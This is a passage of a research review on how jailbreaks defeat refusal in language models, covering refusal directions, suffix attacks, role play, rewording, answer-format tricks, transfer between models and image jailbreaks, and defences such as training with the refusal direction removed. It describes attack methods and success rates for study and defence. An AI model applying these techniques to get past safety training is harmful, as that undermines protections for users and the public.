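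They then added suffixes, which reduced the refusal features by 72 per cent on Gemma and 35 per cent on Llama. In an example on Gemma, once a suffix had strongly reduced the refusal features, suppressing the harm features as well made little further difference. This would be expected if the suffix had already cut off the information about harm, but also if little refusal activity was left to remove. The search method of Zou and colleagues did not work well on either model, so most of the suffixes were readable phrases that presented the request as fiction or satire. These may not act in the same way as gibberish suffixes.

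The knockout experiment is much stronger evidence than the rewording experiment that displacement at the template tokens causes the jailbreak. If the template tokens cannot attend to the suffix, their activations must be what they would have been without it, apart from any effect of position. The knockout therefore cancels the displacement at those tokens, and the attack fails even though the reply can still attend to the suffix.

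The knockout cancels the whole displacement, including the orthogonal shift, and patching copies the entire attention output, so neither test can show that the push along the refusal direction is what makes the attack work. To test that, researchers would have to restore only the component along that direction during a successful attack and see whether the model refuses. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and colleagues did this.

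In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) started from successful jailbreaks and replaced small parts of the activations with their values from the plain request, which the model had refused. Each replacement affected one token along one interpretable direction. Restoring the refusal took an average of six to eight replacements in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and about nine in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B. A small part of the displacement can evidently determine whether the model refuses, at least as measured by the first word of the reply, which was their main test.

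The location of these replacements also fits the attention account. In Llama's early layers, they fell mostly on the tokens of the user's message. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards the template tokens, as if the information that leads to refusal had moved there.

However, the directions came from a sparse autoencoder and were not the refusal direction. The best set of directions could also differ between jailbreaks, which came from a collection of 35 methods, many of them quite unlike a suffix search. Kumar and Ahuja argue that different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, so a single explanation for all of them could miss why a particular one works.

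## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

People can write jailbreaks themselves, without a computer search. They ask a model to play a character without rules, put a request inside a story, argue for it, reword it or ask for an answer in an unusual format. Many of these attacks are fixed texts with a gap for the request, so they are universal in much the same sense as a universal suffix. In *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), one role-play text succeeded on 75 per cent of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4.

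### A change of meaning

A suffix has no size limit, unlike a universal perturbation, but it leaves the words of the request in place. Role play and rewording change what the user is asking for. Asking for a scene in a novel differs from asking plainly, and sometimes deserves a different answer, so "small perturbation" does not describe these jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues instead locate the failure in the reply, where a jailbreak draws out an ability that the developers meant to restrict, whereas a classic adversarial example causes an error.

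One can still measure a displacement, but it mixes the effect of the attack with the effects of changes in genre, subject and length. A reworded request may move towards harmless prompts only because it is less harmful.

Unlike a suffix, text placed before a request, such as a role-play introduction, can also change the activations of the request itself, and with them the model's representation of how harmful the request is.

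### Subtracting one attack to stop another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well, they averaged the displacement in a middle layer at the end of the instruction to get a *jailbreak vector*.

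The individual displacements clustered by type, so the types differ. All the vectors still had positive cosines with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. These cosines are weaker evidence of a shared direction than they seem, because every vector is computed by subtracting the same average for the plain requests. That alone can produce cosines of this size, as it could for the 11 kinds of refusal.

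Steering experiments give better evidence. The researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn while the model replied. Average success fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length only reduced it to between 57 and 71 per cent. On the three models for which the researchers computed a vector from gibberish suffixes, subtracting that vector stopped every attack in the test, including role play and requests for poems. Adding jailbreak vectors to harmful requests produced success rates of 27 to 93 per cent, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for a random vector.

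A flat boundary with a shared normal predicts this. Any attack that reliably moves requests across such a boundary must include a suffix push or its equivalent, whatever else it does to the activations. Subtracting that attack's vector therefore moves any other prompt back by the same amount. The attacks can differ in every other respect, so the clusters are consistent with this explanation.

The result tells us less about how each attack crosses the decision boundary. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves activations towards those of plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refuse. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that the subtraction undid the attack or that it made the model refuse everything.

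Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also tested whether jailbreaks work by hiding the harm in a request, one candidate for a common mechanism. Most successful types of jailbreak lowered the activation's cosine similarity with a harmfulness direction, but the types with larger drops didn't consistently succeed more often. Requests for poems produced some of the largest drops but worked only 30 to 63 per cent of the time, while one persona attack on Qwen produced a smaller drop and worked 97 per cent of the time.

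### Distance from the harmless prompts

A simpler idea is that a jailbreak succeeds by moving a request's activation towards those of harmless prompts. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) found the plane in which the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts varied most, then drew a line between the centres of the two groups. They measured how far along this line three attacks moved a request. One attack searches for gibberish suffixes, another for readable text, and the third has a second language model reword the request.

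Successful prompts ended up closer to the harmless centre, on average, than failed prompts from the same attack. The one exception was rewording on Gemma 7B, a model that barely separated the two groups in the first place. But comparing *different* attacks gives another picture. These are average distances from the harmless centre:

| Model | Plain requests | Suffixes that worked | Rewordings that failed | Rewordings that worked |
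|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 85.0 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 59.1 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 35.9 |

On all four models, the rewordings that failed lay closer to the harmless prompts than the suffixes that worked did. Position along this line therefore can't determine whether a model refuses or complies, at least if the threshold is the same for every attack.

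The change in meaning may explain this. Lin and colleagues counted unrelated replies as failures, and some rewordings may have changed the request so much that nothing harmful was left to answer. That change still counts as progress along a line from harmful to harmless prompts. A line from refused to answered prompts would suit the question better.

### A closed region instead of a line

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues that small samples misled earlier researchers. *JailbreakLens* (2024), for example, had reported a consistent link between changes in a model's representation of harm and changes in a few key components across seven kinds of jailbreak and five models. When Gao and colleagues repeated its plot with 100 prompts per type, a line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and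 harmless prompts, no line separated the groups, and half of the jailbreaks lay among the harmful prompts.

Gao and colleagues analysed 32,507 prompts and seven attack methods on one model, Vicuna-7B. Most of the methods optimise their text. The two closest to ordinary language are rewording by a second model and drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters. All seven moved activations out of the area that harmful prompts occupied, most strongly in the lower and middle layers. Gao and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on whether activations lie inside a closed region, which jailbreaks leave, and that a single flat boundary does not describe this correctly.

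If they are right, attacks need not share a direction, because an attack can leave a closed region in any direction. The region's boundary would also be the kind in Theorem 2, bending towards the prompts on all sides.

To test the idea, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. The model resisted over 99 per cent of these prompts before the shift, but this rate dropped sharply once the shift was long enough. If the boundary were flat, random shifts should reverse at most about half of the refusals, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. A resistance rate far below half would therefore be evidence of curvature, provided that the model still worked normally.

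When Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery added random vectors, some replies broke off or no longer addressed the question, and such damage could also lower the refusal rate. The overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is ambiguous too, because Gao and colleagues observed it after reducing activations with thousands of entries to two dimensions. Groups that overlap in two dimensions can still lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the full space.

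### Where the types differ

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against a shared direction. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts on five models, a collection that Kumar and Ahuja later used. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

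The probes were right at least 70 per cent of the time on new prompts from jailbreak types included in their training, and over 80 per cent on three of the models. When the researchers left one type out of training, accuracy on that type was typically below 70 per cent and often worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently well only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, though they allow that there might be universal features their probes missed.

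Another possible explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the type of attack, which doesn't help with a type they have never seen. Success rates differed widely between types, so a probe could score well this way. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median type worked 4 per cent of the time and the best one 40 per cent. The steering results suggest that the types share a common component, but these probes may not have learned it because they could score well without it.

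*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that jailbreaks succeed by different routes. It measured successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along separate harmfulness and refusal directions. Persona prompts kept the harm signal but lost the refusal signal. Rewording, the closest thing to persuasion in the study, did the reverse, and requests disguised as code lost both signals.

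The rewording result is hard to reconcile with the geometric account, because those prompts scored high on refusal and the model answered them anyway. But the choice of layer matters, because the contrast comes from layer 27 of Llama, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and at layer 12 they are almost the same.

The signals also changed after the reply began. For persona prompts and rewordings, the harm and refusal signals were both strong over the first 32 tokens of the reply, but by then it was too late to stop the reply.

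Some jailbreaks work through even narrower mechanisms. *ASGuard* (2025) traces tense-changing jailbreaks to attention heads that respond to grammatical tense. Kumar and Ahuja examined one successful persona prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and restored the refusal with two changes at layer 11. They strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token and weakened a feature for harmless programming questions at a punctuation mark. The first change could plausibly apply to many attacks, while the second looks particular to this persona. This is a single example, and the analysis relies on people's interpretations of the features.

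### When the answer is a single letter

Answer format is a cleaner case than role play because the question's subject stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1 8B refused about 10 per cent of the open questions and Qwen3 8B about 1 per cent, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Most of the drop came from requiring the models to answer with only a letter, rather than from listing the options.

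The researchers estimated which next token each layer would predict. For open questions that Llama tended to refuse, the probability of a first word that begins a refusal grew gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal word stayed low.

The activations also differed between the two versions. For questions that Llama usually refused, their cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice version. It was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. The multiple-choice format seems to move the prompt away from refusal, as a successful suffix does, although the results on Qwen were much weaker.

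Epifantsev and colleagues attribute the effect to the model quickly choosing an answer letter, which pre-empts a slower, competing refusal. When they switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that most favoured the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusing word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers did almost nothing. In Qwen, the intervention did not restore refusal.

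Competition between the letter and the refusal can't explain the whole effect. The cosine was already low at layer 11, but the letter takes over at layers 15 to 18, and the ten heads lie in layers 24 to 31. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model reads a prompt, so something about the format must weaken the refusal signal before the letter takes over.

It is also debatable whether the model has made a mistake, because a single letter reveals far less than a written explanation and the two formats are therefore not quite equivalent requests.

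### Why the boundary lies where it does

These measurements describe what happens inside a model, but they don't explain why a persona or an encoding works. In 2023, Wei and colleagues offered an explanation that uses no geometry, proposing two ways in which safety training fails.

The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. GPT-4 complied with 7 of 32 harmful requests when asked to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, and with 2 when asked to open with a neutral greeting. It complied with 8 when the prompt ruled out the usual wording of refusals, and with none when those rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but both comparisons support the idea.

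The other is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form that it was never trained to refuse. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the harmful requests written in a simple encoding. GPT-4 answered about a third of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent, mostly because it could not decode them.

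Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack and even a harmless question framed the same way, which fits evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests. In geometric terms, training had moved the boundary around role-play prompts and left gaps elsewhere.

This account explains why the boundary lies where it does, while geometry explains how a particular input crosses it. Both can be right, and two causes in training need not produce two directions in the activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that jailbreak vectors worked across the two categories. Chua and colleagues' measurements, however, partly match the categories, though rewording fits neither neatly. Persona attacks, which Wei and colleagues mostly attribute to competing objectives, left the model's recognition of harm intact. Disguising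 a request as code, probably a case of mismatched generalisation, removed that recognition.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly, because the models' weights and training data were private. "Competing objectives" is also loose enough to explain almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. But their account suggests that new jailbreaks will appear wherever a model gains an ability that its safety training doesn't cover. A direction computed from known attacks can't suggest where new ones will appear, though it can show whether a new attack crosses the boundary the same way as the old ones.

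## Why directions are shared across inputs and models

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that many photographs share certain directions and derive universal perturbations from them. Neither explains why a direction that matters for one photograph also matters for most others, or why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. The most likely cause is training, which shapes the decision boundary.

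### Directions that a classifier relies on

Jetley and colleagues argue that photographs share directions because the network uses those directions to tell classes apart. They moved many photographs along the same curved direction and plotted the score of the associated class. The curves had almost the same shape for most photographs and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore roughly a sum of two parts:

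f(x) ≈ g(c) + h(x⊥)

Here c is the photograph's component along the direction, and x⊥ is the rest of the photograph. A step of length s along the direction changes the score by g(c + s) − g(c), because the term that depends on x⊥ cancels. The step therefore has about the same effect on any two photographs with similar values of c, whatever they show.

To test whether these directions are mere defects or help a network classify images, Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each photograph that lay in a chosen subspace. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions often determined the network's decisions, while the flattest directions were much less useful. Adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, also had more of their length in the subspaces that were more useful for classification. An attack confined to one subspace needed only a short perturbation if that subspace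 kept enough of the picture for a person to recognise the object, and a long one if it did not.

They also shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before classification, which discards fine detail. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, fell from 58 to 48 per cent. Minimal perturbations computed for the original network changed 42 per cent of labels, but making them ten times as long raised this to 88 per cent. Even then they were about 1.5 per cent as long as the average photograph's vector. The drop to 42 per cent means little, because a minimal perturbation barely crosses the boundary and falls short if shrinking removes any of it. Shrinking also removes detail of every kind, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the network needed the vulnerable directions. The subspace experiment is much better evidence that it did.

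In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more general version of this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help predict the label, even though a small change can add or erase them. They call these patterns *non-robust features*. The curved directions that Jetley and colleagues describe may be examples, since they look like stripes and other simple textures with no obvious link to the class. Ball and colleagues summarise the 2019 finding as different models learning similar non-robust features, which makes them vulnerable to the same attacks.

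### Dominant labels

If a universal perturbation adds the features of particular classes, a network should misclassify the perturbed photographs as those classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something like this on GoogLeNet in 2016. They drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its photographs received after they added the perturbation. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows within a group pointed to one *dominant label*. The algorithm that computed the perturbation required only that labels change, not that they change to any particular label.

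Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. On the feature account, the pattern contains something the network associates with those labels. Comparing the dominant labels of several patterns for one network would help distinguish the two explanations. The same labels should dominate for every pattern if region size is the cause, but they could easily differ between patterns if the cause is the features each pattern contains.

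### Transfer between image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each network's universal perturbation on the five other networks. In this table, each row is the network they used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network they tested it on. The entries are fooling rates in per cent, with the perturbation's l∞ norm capped at 10.

| Pattern from | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
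|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 93.3 | 74.0 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The VGG-19 pattern fooled every other network on at least 53 per cent of photographs. Only four transfer rates in the table are above 70 per cent, and they are between similar networks (VGG-16 and VGG-19, and CaffeNet and VGG-F). The other 26 average 49 per cent. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so similar data could account for much of that 49 per cent, but the higher rates for the two pairs suggest a network's design matters too.

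Transfer is also asymmetric. The VGG-16 pattern fooled VGG-F on 63 per cent of photographs, while the VGG-F pattern fooled VGG-16 on 42 per cent. VGG-F is easier to fool in general, as its high fooling rate under its own pattern shows. But the source of the pattern also matters, since the VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 63 per cent of photographs and the VGG-F pattern on 47 per cent.

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a geometric cause by measuring the *principal angles* between the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when the new directions must be perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of a matrix A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B do the same for the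 other, then the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

Suppose one plane in ordinary space contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then AᵀB has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The first angle is 0 because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt between them around that line.

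Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space would be nearly orthogonal, with even the smallest principal angle at about 75 degrees. The first few angles between the LeNet and NiN subspaces were very small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted the boundary of VGG-16 along a direction computed from CaffeNet, and it bent towards most of the photographs they show.

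They take this as the reason universal perturbations transfer. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries of two different networks should bend along the same directions. According to the feature account, they do so because the same patterns predict the labels for both networks. The networks don't even need to be trained on the same pictures. Jetley and colleagues point out that the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks trained on different subsets of the data.

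### Transfer between language models

Suffixes optimised on one language model also work on others, though unreliably. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked much better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama, which they describe as the more strongly aligned model. As with VGG-16 and VGG-F, Qwen may be easier to attack, or optimising against a harder model may produce stronger suffixes, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

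When suffixes made on Llama were tested on Qwen, the regression coefficients were 1.34 for suffix push and −1.26 for refusal connectivity, the same signs as for suffixes made on Qwen. The predicted chance of success for a typical request and an average suffix was about 0.15 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for suffixes made on Qwen. Suffixes made on Qwen succeeded so rarely on Llama that no coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero.

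In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model and defined the prompt's *strength* on that model as the average harmfulness score of those replies.

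To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the nearest activations. The similarity is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. For example, if the prompts nearest to A are B and C in one model, and B and D in the other, the models share one link out of three. Rotating all of a model's activations would not change the similarity, because it depends only on which prompts lie close together.

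The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak prompt's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The harmless prompts used to compare the models should not trigger refusal, so the result links jailbreak transfer to how models represent ordinary text.

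Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Representational similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and jailbreaks transferred better to the imitated model. They conclude that similar representations cause transfer. The experiment supports this, but imitation changes a model in many ways, and the gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity. Training the models to imitate a third model instead would be a natural control.

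### The same answers from different insides

Two models that share a vulnerability need not have the same refusal direction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors.

The two-pixel camera scores a picture with F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 30. Suppose a second camera stores the second pixel with its sign reversed and gives it a weight of −4, so both cameras label every picture identically. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) to the picture (5, 5) lowers F from 5 to 0 in both cameras. But adding the same vector to the *stored* numbers lowers F by 5 in the first camera and raises it by 1.4 in the second.

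Gupta and colleagues calculate how well attacks transfer between networks whose internal vectors have H entries and differ only by a random rotation. Input attacks transfer perfectly, because the networks compute the same function. When the strongest internal attack on one network is applied to another, the size of its effect averages about √(2/(πH)) of the original, or 1.2 per cent for H = 4,096, and the effect is as likely to help the target network as to harm it.

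The experiments agree with the theory, even though real networks differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations made for one copy worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the others, but perturbations of a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer. The exceptions came from the first hidden layer, where the copies may have diverged less.

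Language models behaved similarly when the researchers placed trained vectors, rather than tokens, before a request. These vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, but often worked on 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in later training. The average cosine between the activations of any two of those versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Yet some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Internal attacks therefore seem to depend on the axes lining up, as the theory predicts. The attacks were unstable, though, so this evidence is weaker than that from the image classifiers.

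A refusal direction therefore belongs to one model or a family of closely related models. A suffix can still work on two models with unrelated refusal directions, because the same tokens produce a separate displacement in each model. Transfer between models is poor evidence that they share a direction, even if both displacements point away from refusal.

### Models that read images

Vision-language models connect adversarial images to jailbreaks because they accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, an image encoder processes the picture, and a small connector network converts the result into vectors that a language model processes along with the user's words. An attacker can make small changes to the pixels, as in the original experiments on classifiers, to try to stop the model from refusing a request.

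Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, and it was universal in the sense that it also worked for requests not used to make it. But these images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the one attacked. Images that jailbroke eight models at once also failed on models outside the group.

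The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image made to attack the first raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60, compared with 87.5 on the attacked model. Further training of a single model also gradually weakened the attack. The attack did not transfer between two models that started from the same weights when only one had a preliminary stage of training for its connector. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the connector plays a critical part.

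Gupta and colleagues later found evidence for this. Just after the connector, no two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly, but models built on the same language model became similar again by its last layer. When they optimised changes to the vectors just after the connector, against the language model alone, the resulting attacks did transfer. Text suffixes also transferred between these models, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a picture acts on the language model much like an internal attack, whereas text is the data that language models share.

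Image encoders can also differ in which parts of a picture matter most to them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that one encoder spread its attention over several regions while another concentrated on a few patches. A perturbation made for one could therefore miss the regions the other relies on.

Schaeffer and colleagues had also suggested a simpler reason for the failures. A suffix of 20 tokens allows about 10^100 possibilities, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels allows about 10^2,000,000. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that exploits only the peculiarities of the attacked model. They did not claim that transferable images don't exist, and Cui, Li and colleagues have since reported universal images that transfer from a single attacked model to others (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

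That result shows that images can transfer between models with different internal geometry, despite the earlier failures. An image is input data, and encoders trained on similar images may respond alike to some of its contents. Huang and colleagues found that patterns that only disrupt recognition transferred well between the CLIP encoders they tested. It is probably harder to find a pattern that also survives each model's connector and leads the language model to comply.

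### Features, data or geometry

Shared features are the explanation that best fits the evidence from image classifiers. They explain why one direction affects many photographs, why adversarial perturbations lie in subspaces useful for classification, and why different networks are vulnerable to the same pattern. Shared curvature describes how the pattern crosses the decision boundary, but it doesn't explain why two networks have the same curvature. A plausible reason is that they learned the same features.

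Shared training data is part of that cause, because models learn their features from data. But shared data alone would predict more similarity between models than there is. The ten copied classifiers had the same training data and still differed internally. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that in language models, even the vulnerabilities to text can differ between training runs.

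The feature account of suffixes is plausible but incomplete. Wallace and colleagues' triggers are the clearest case in text, since words common in contradictions made a model label other inputs as contradictions. None of the studies of gibberish suffixes identifies a comparable feature. Similar representations predict transfer between chat models, but they don't show what the suffix adds. A suffix that reduces the request's influence on the model may work without adding much that is specific to compliance.

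### Does a model need refusal?

Jetley and colleagues' strongest claim is that a classifier's vulnerable directions are the ones it needs to classify inputs. Refusal seems different, because Wollschläger and colleagues could remove a refusal vector while reducing truthfulness only slightly, although they had chosen the vector partly for its small side effects. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that developers sometimes accidentally remove part of a model's safety training when they add image input. The model then gains an ability while losing some of its tendency to refuse, which would be odd if its other abilities depended on refusal.

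This evidence is indirect, and it concerns refusal rather than the recognition of harm. A model could hardly understand a harmful request without representing much of what makes it harmful. Models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal along partly separate directions.

The claim may apply better to the abilities that compete with refusal and that jailbreaks exploit, such as following instructions or attending to the latest words in a prompt. Suppressing these abilities would make the model less useful, much as discarding curved directions makes a classifier less accurate. The steering experiments of Joad and colleagues are consistent with this, since every direction that made a model refuse harmful requests more often also made it refuse harmless ones more often.

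## What the geometry predicts about defences

If shared geometry makes universal attacks possible, changing that geometry should weaken them. Defences therefore test this explanation, but a successful defence supports it only if rival explanations would have predicted failure. Many defences work for reasons unrelated to directions or boundaries, the simplest being that the model refuses more requests of every kind.

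### Training against known attacks

Many universal perturbations can lie in one subspace, so training a network against a few of them should leave others that work. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations and continued training the network, adding one of the ten to about half of the photographs. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent before retraining. A second round with ten fresh perturbations gave 80.0 per cent, and further rounds never improved on the first.

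The subspace account makes this unsurprising. Ten patterns span at most ten dimensions. If the shared subspace has about 100, even complete immunity to the ten patterns and all their mixtures would leave about 90 dimensions open to attack, and a typical vector in the subspace would lose only about 5 per cent of its length. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the new perturbations avoided the old ten directions, or whether the retrained network kept the same subspace. Ten examples may also be too few for the network to learn from, whatever the geometry.

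Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, ran a similar comparison on language models. One method trained the model to refuse requests carrying adversarial suffixes, from a pool that it kept updating. Another made worst-case changes to the token embeddings. Their own method removed the refusal direction from the activations during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. They then attacked each trained model afresh. These are the attack success rates on Mistral 7B, in per cent:

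| Training | New suffixes | Rewordings by a second model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary refusals | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| Pool of suffixes | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |

Training on suffixes protected Mistral against new suffixes much better than the experiment on VGG-F would suggest, perhaps because the pool of suffixes kept changing. But it helped little more than ordinary refusal training against reworded requests. Training without the refusal direction helped against both, as expected if both attacks use that direction.

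The results for the other models are less clear-cut. On Llama 3 8B, new suffixes still succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time after training on suffixes, compared with 28.3 per cent after ordinary refusal training, but the success of rewordings fell from 29.1 to 19.4 per cent. On Gemma 7B, handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time both after ordinary refusal training and after training with the direction removed.

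Removing the refusal direction protected against rewordings better than every other method on all three models, which is the best evidence here for the geometric explanation. The results for suffixes are much weaker evidence, because perturbing the embeddings, which requires no knowledge of that direction, did almost as well on Mistral and slightly better on Llama.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations, because in some late layers the direction outranked nearly all of 99 random vectors. This test is very easy to pass. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction, so a vector could outrank them all and still be nearly perpendicular to the worst direction.

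Some suffixes still worked on the retrained Llama. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, the model switched to Italian or slang, and they suggest computing the direction from more varied text. This looks like what the geometry predicts, that training along one direction leaves some attacks uncovered, but a couple of examples are too few to establish it.

### Giving refusal more than one support

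Later methods extend the idea of training without the refusal direction. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) masks out refusal features during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* removes one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and also trains the model to recover after a harmful opening. It reports about 95 per cent lower attack success across four model families and six attacks, but because it uses both techniques, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from removing the direction.

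The closest counterpart to repeated retraining on VGG-F is *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026). In each round, Coalson and Hong find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. The average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak fell to 1.6 per cent. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models have several refusal directions that work independently, and that the jailbreaks could not suppress all of them.

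Repetition therefore seems more promising here than it was on VGG-F, though the procedures differ in an important way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained against particular attacks, one batch at a time, whereas Coalson and Hong keep every earlier direction switched off, so repairing an old mechanism can't satisfy a new round.

This success could come from a larger margin at a single boundary, so it does not show that refusal now has several boundaries. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 3. If each signal is 2, the model refuses, but removing either one makes it comply. If training raises both signals to 4, the model still refuses when either one is removed. The boundary is the same straight line in both cases, but the margin grows from about 0.7 to 3.5.

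A low attack success rate alone is also weak evidence about geometry. In the results Coalson and Hong list, ordinary refusal training on Llama-2 7B lowered average attack success from 14.2 to 2.2 per cent, but it also lowered compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous from 72 to 30 per cent. With their own method, compliance with harmless prompts averaged 88.5 per cent across the models they tested, so indiscriminate refusal can't be the main reason it works.

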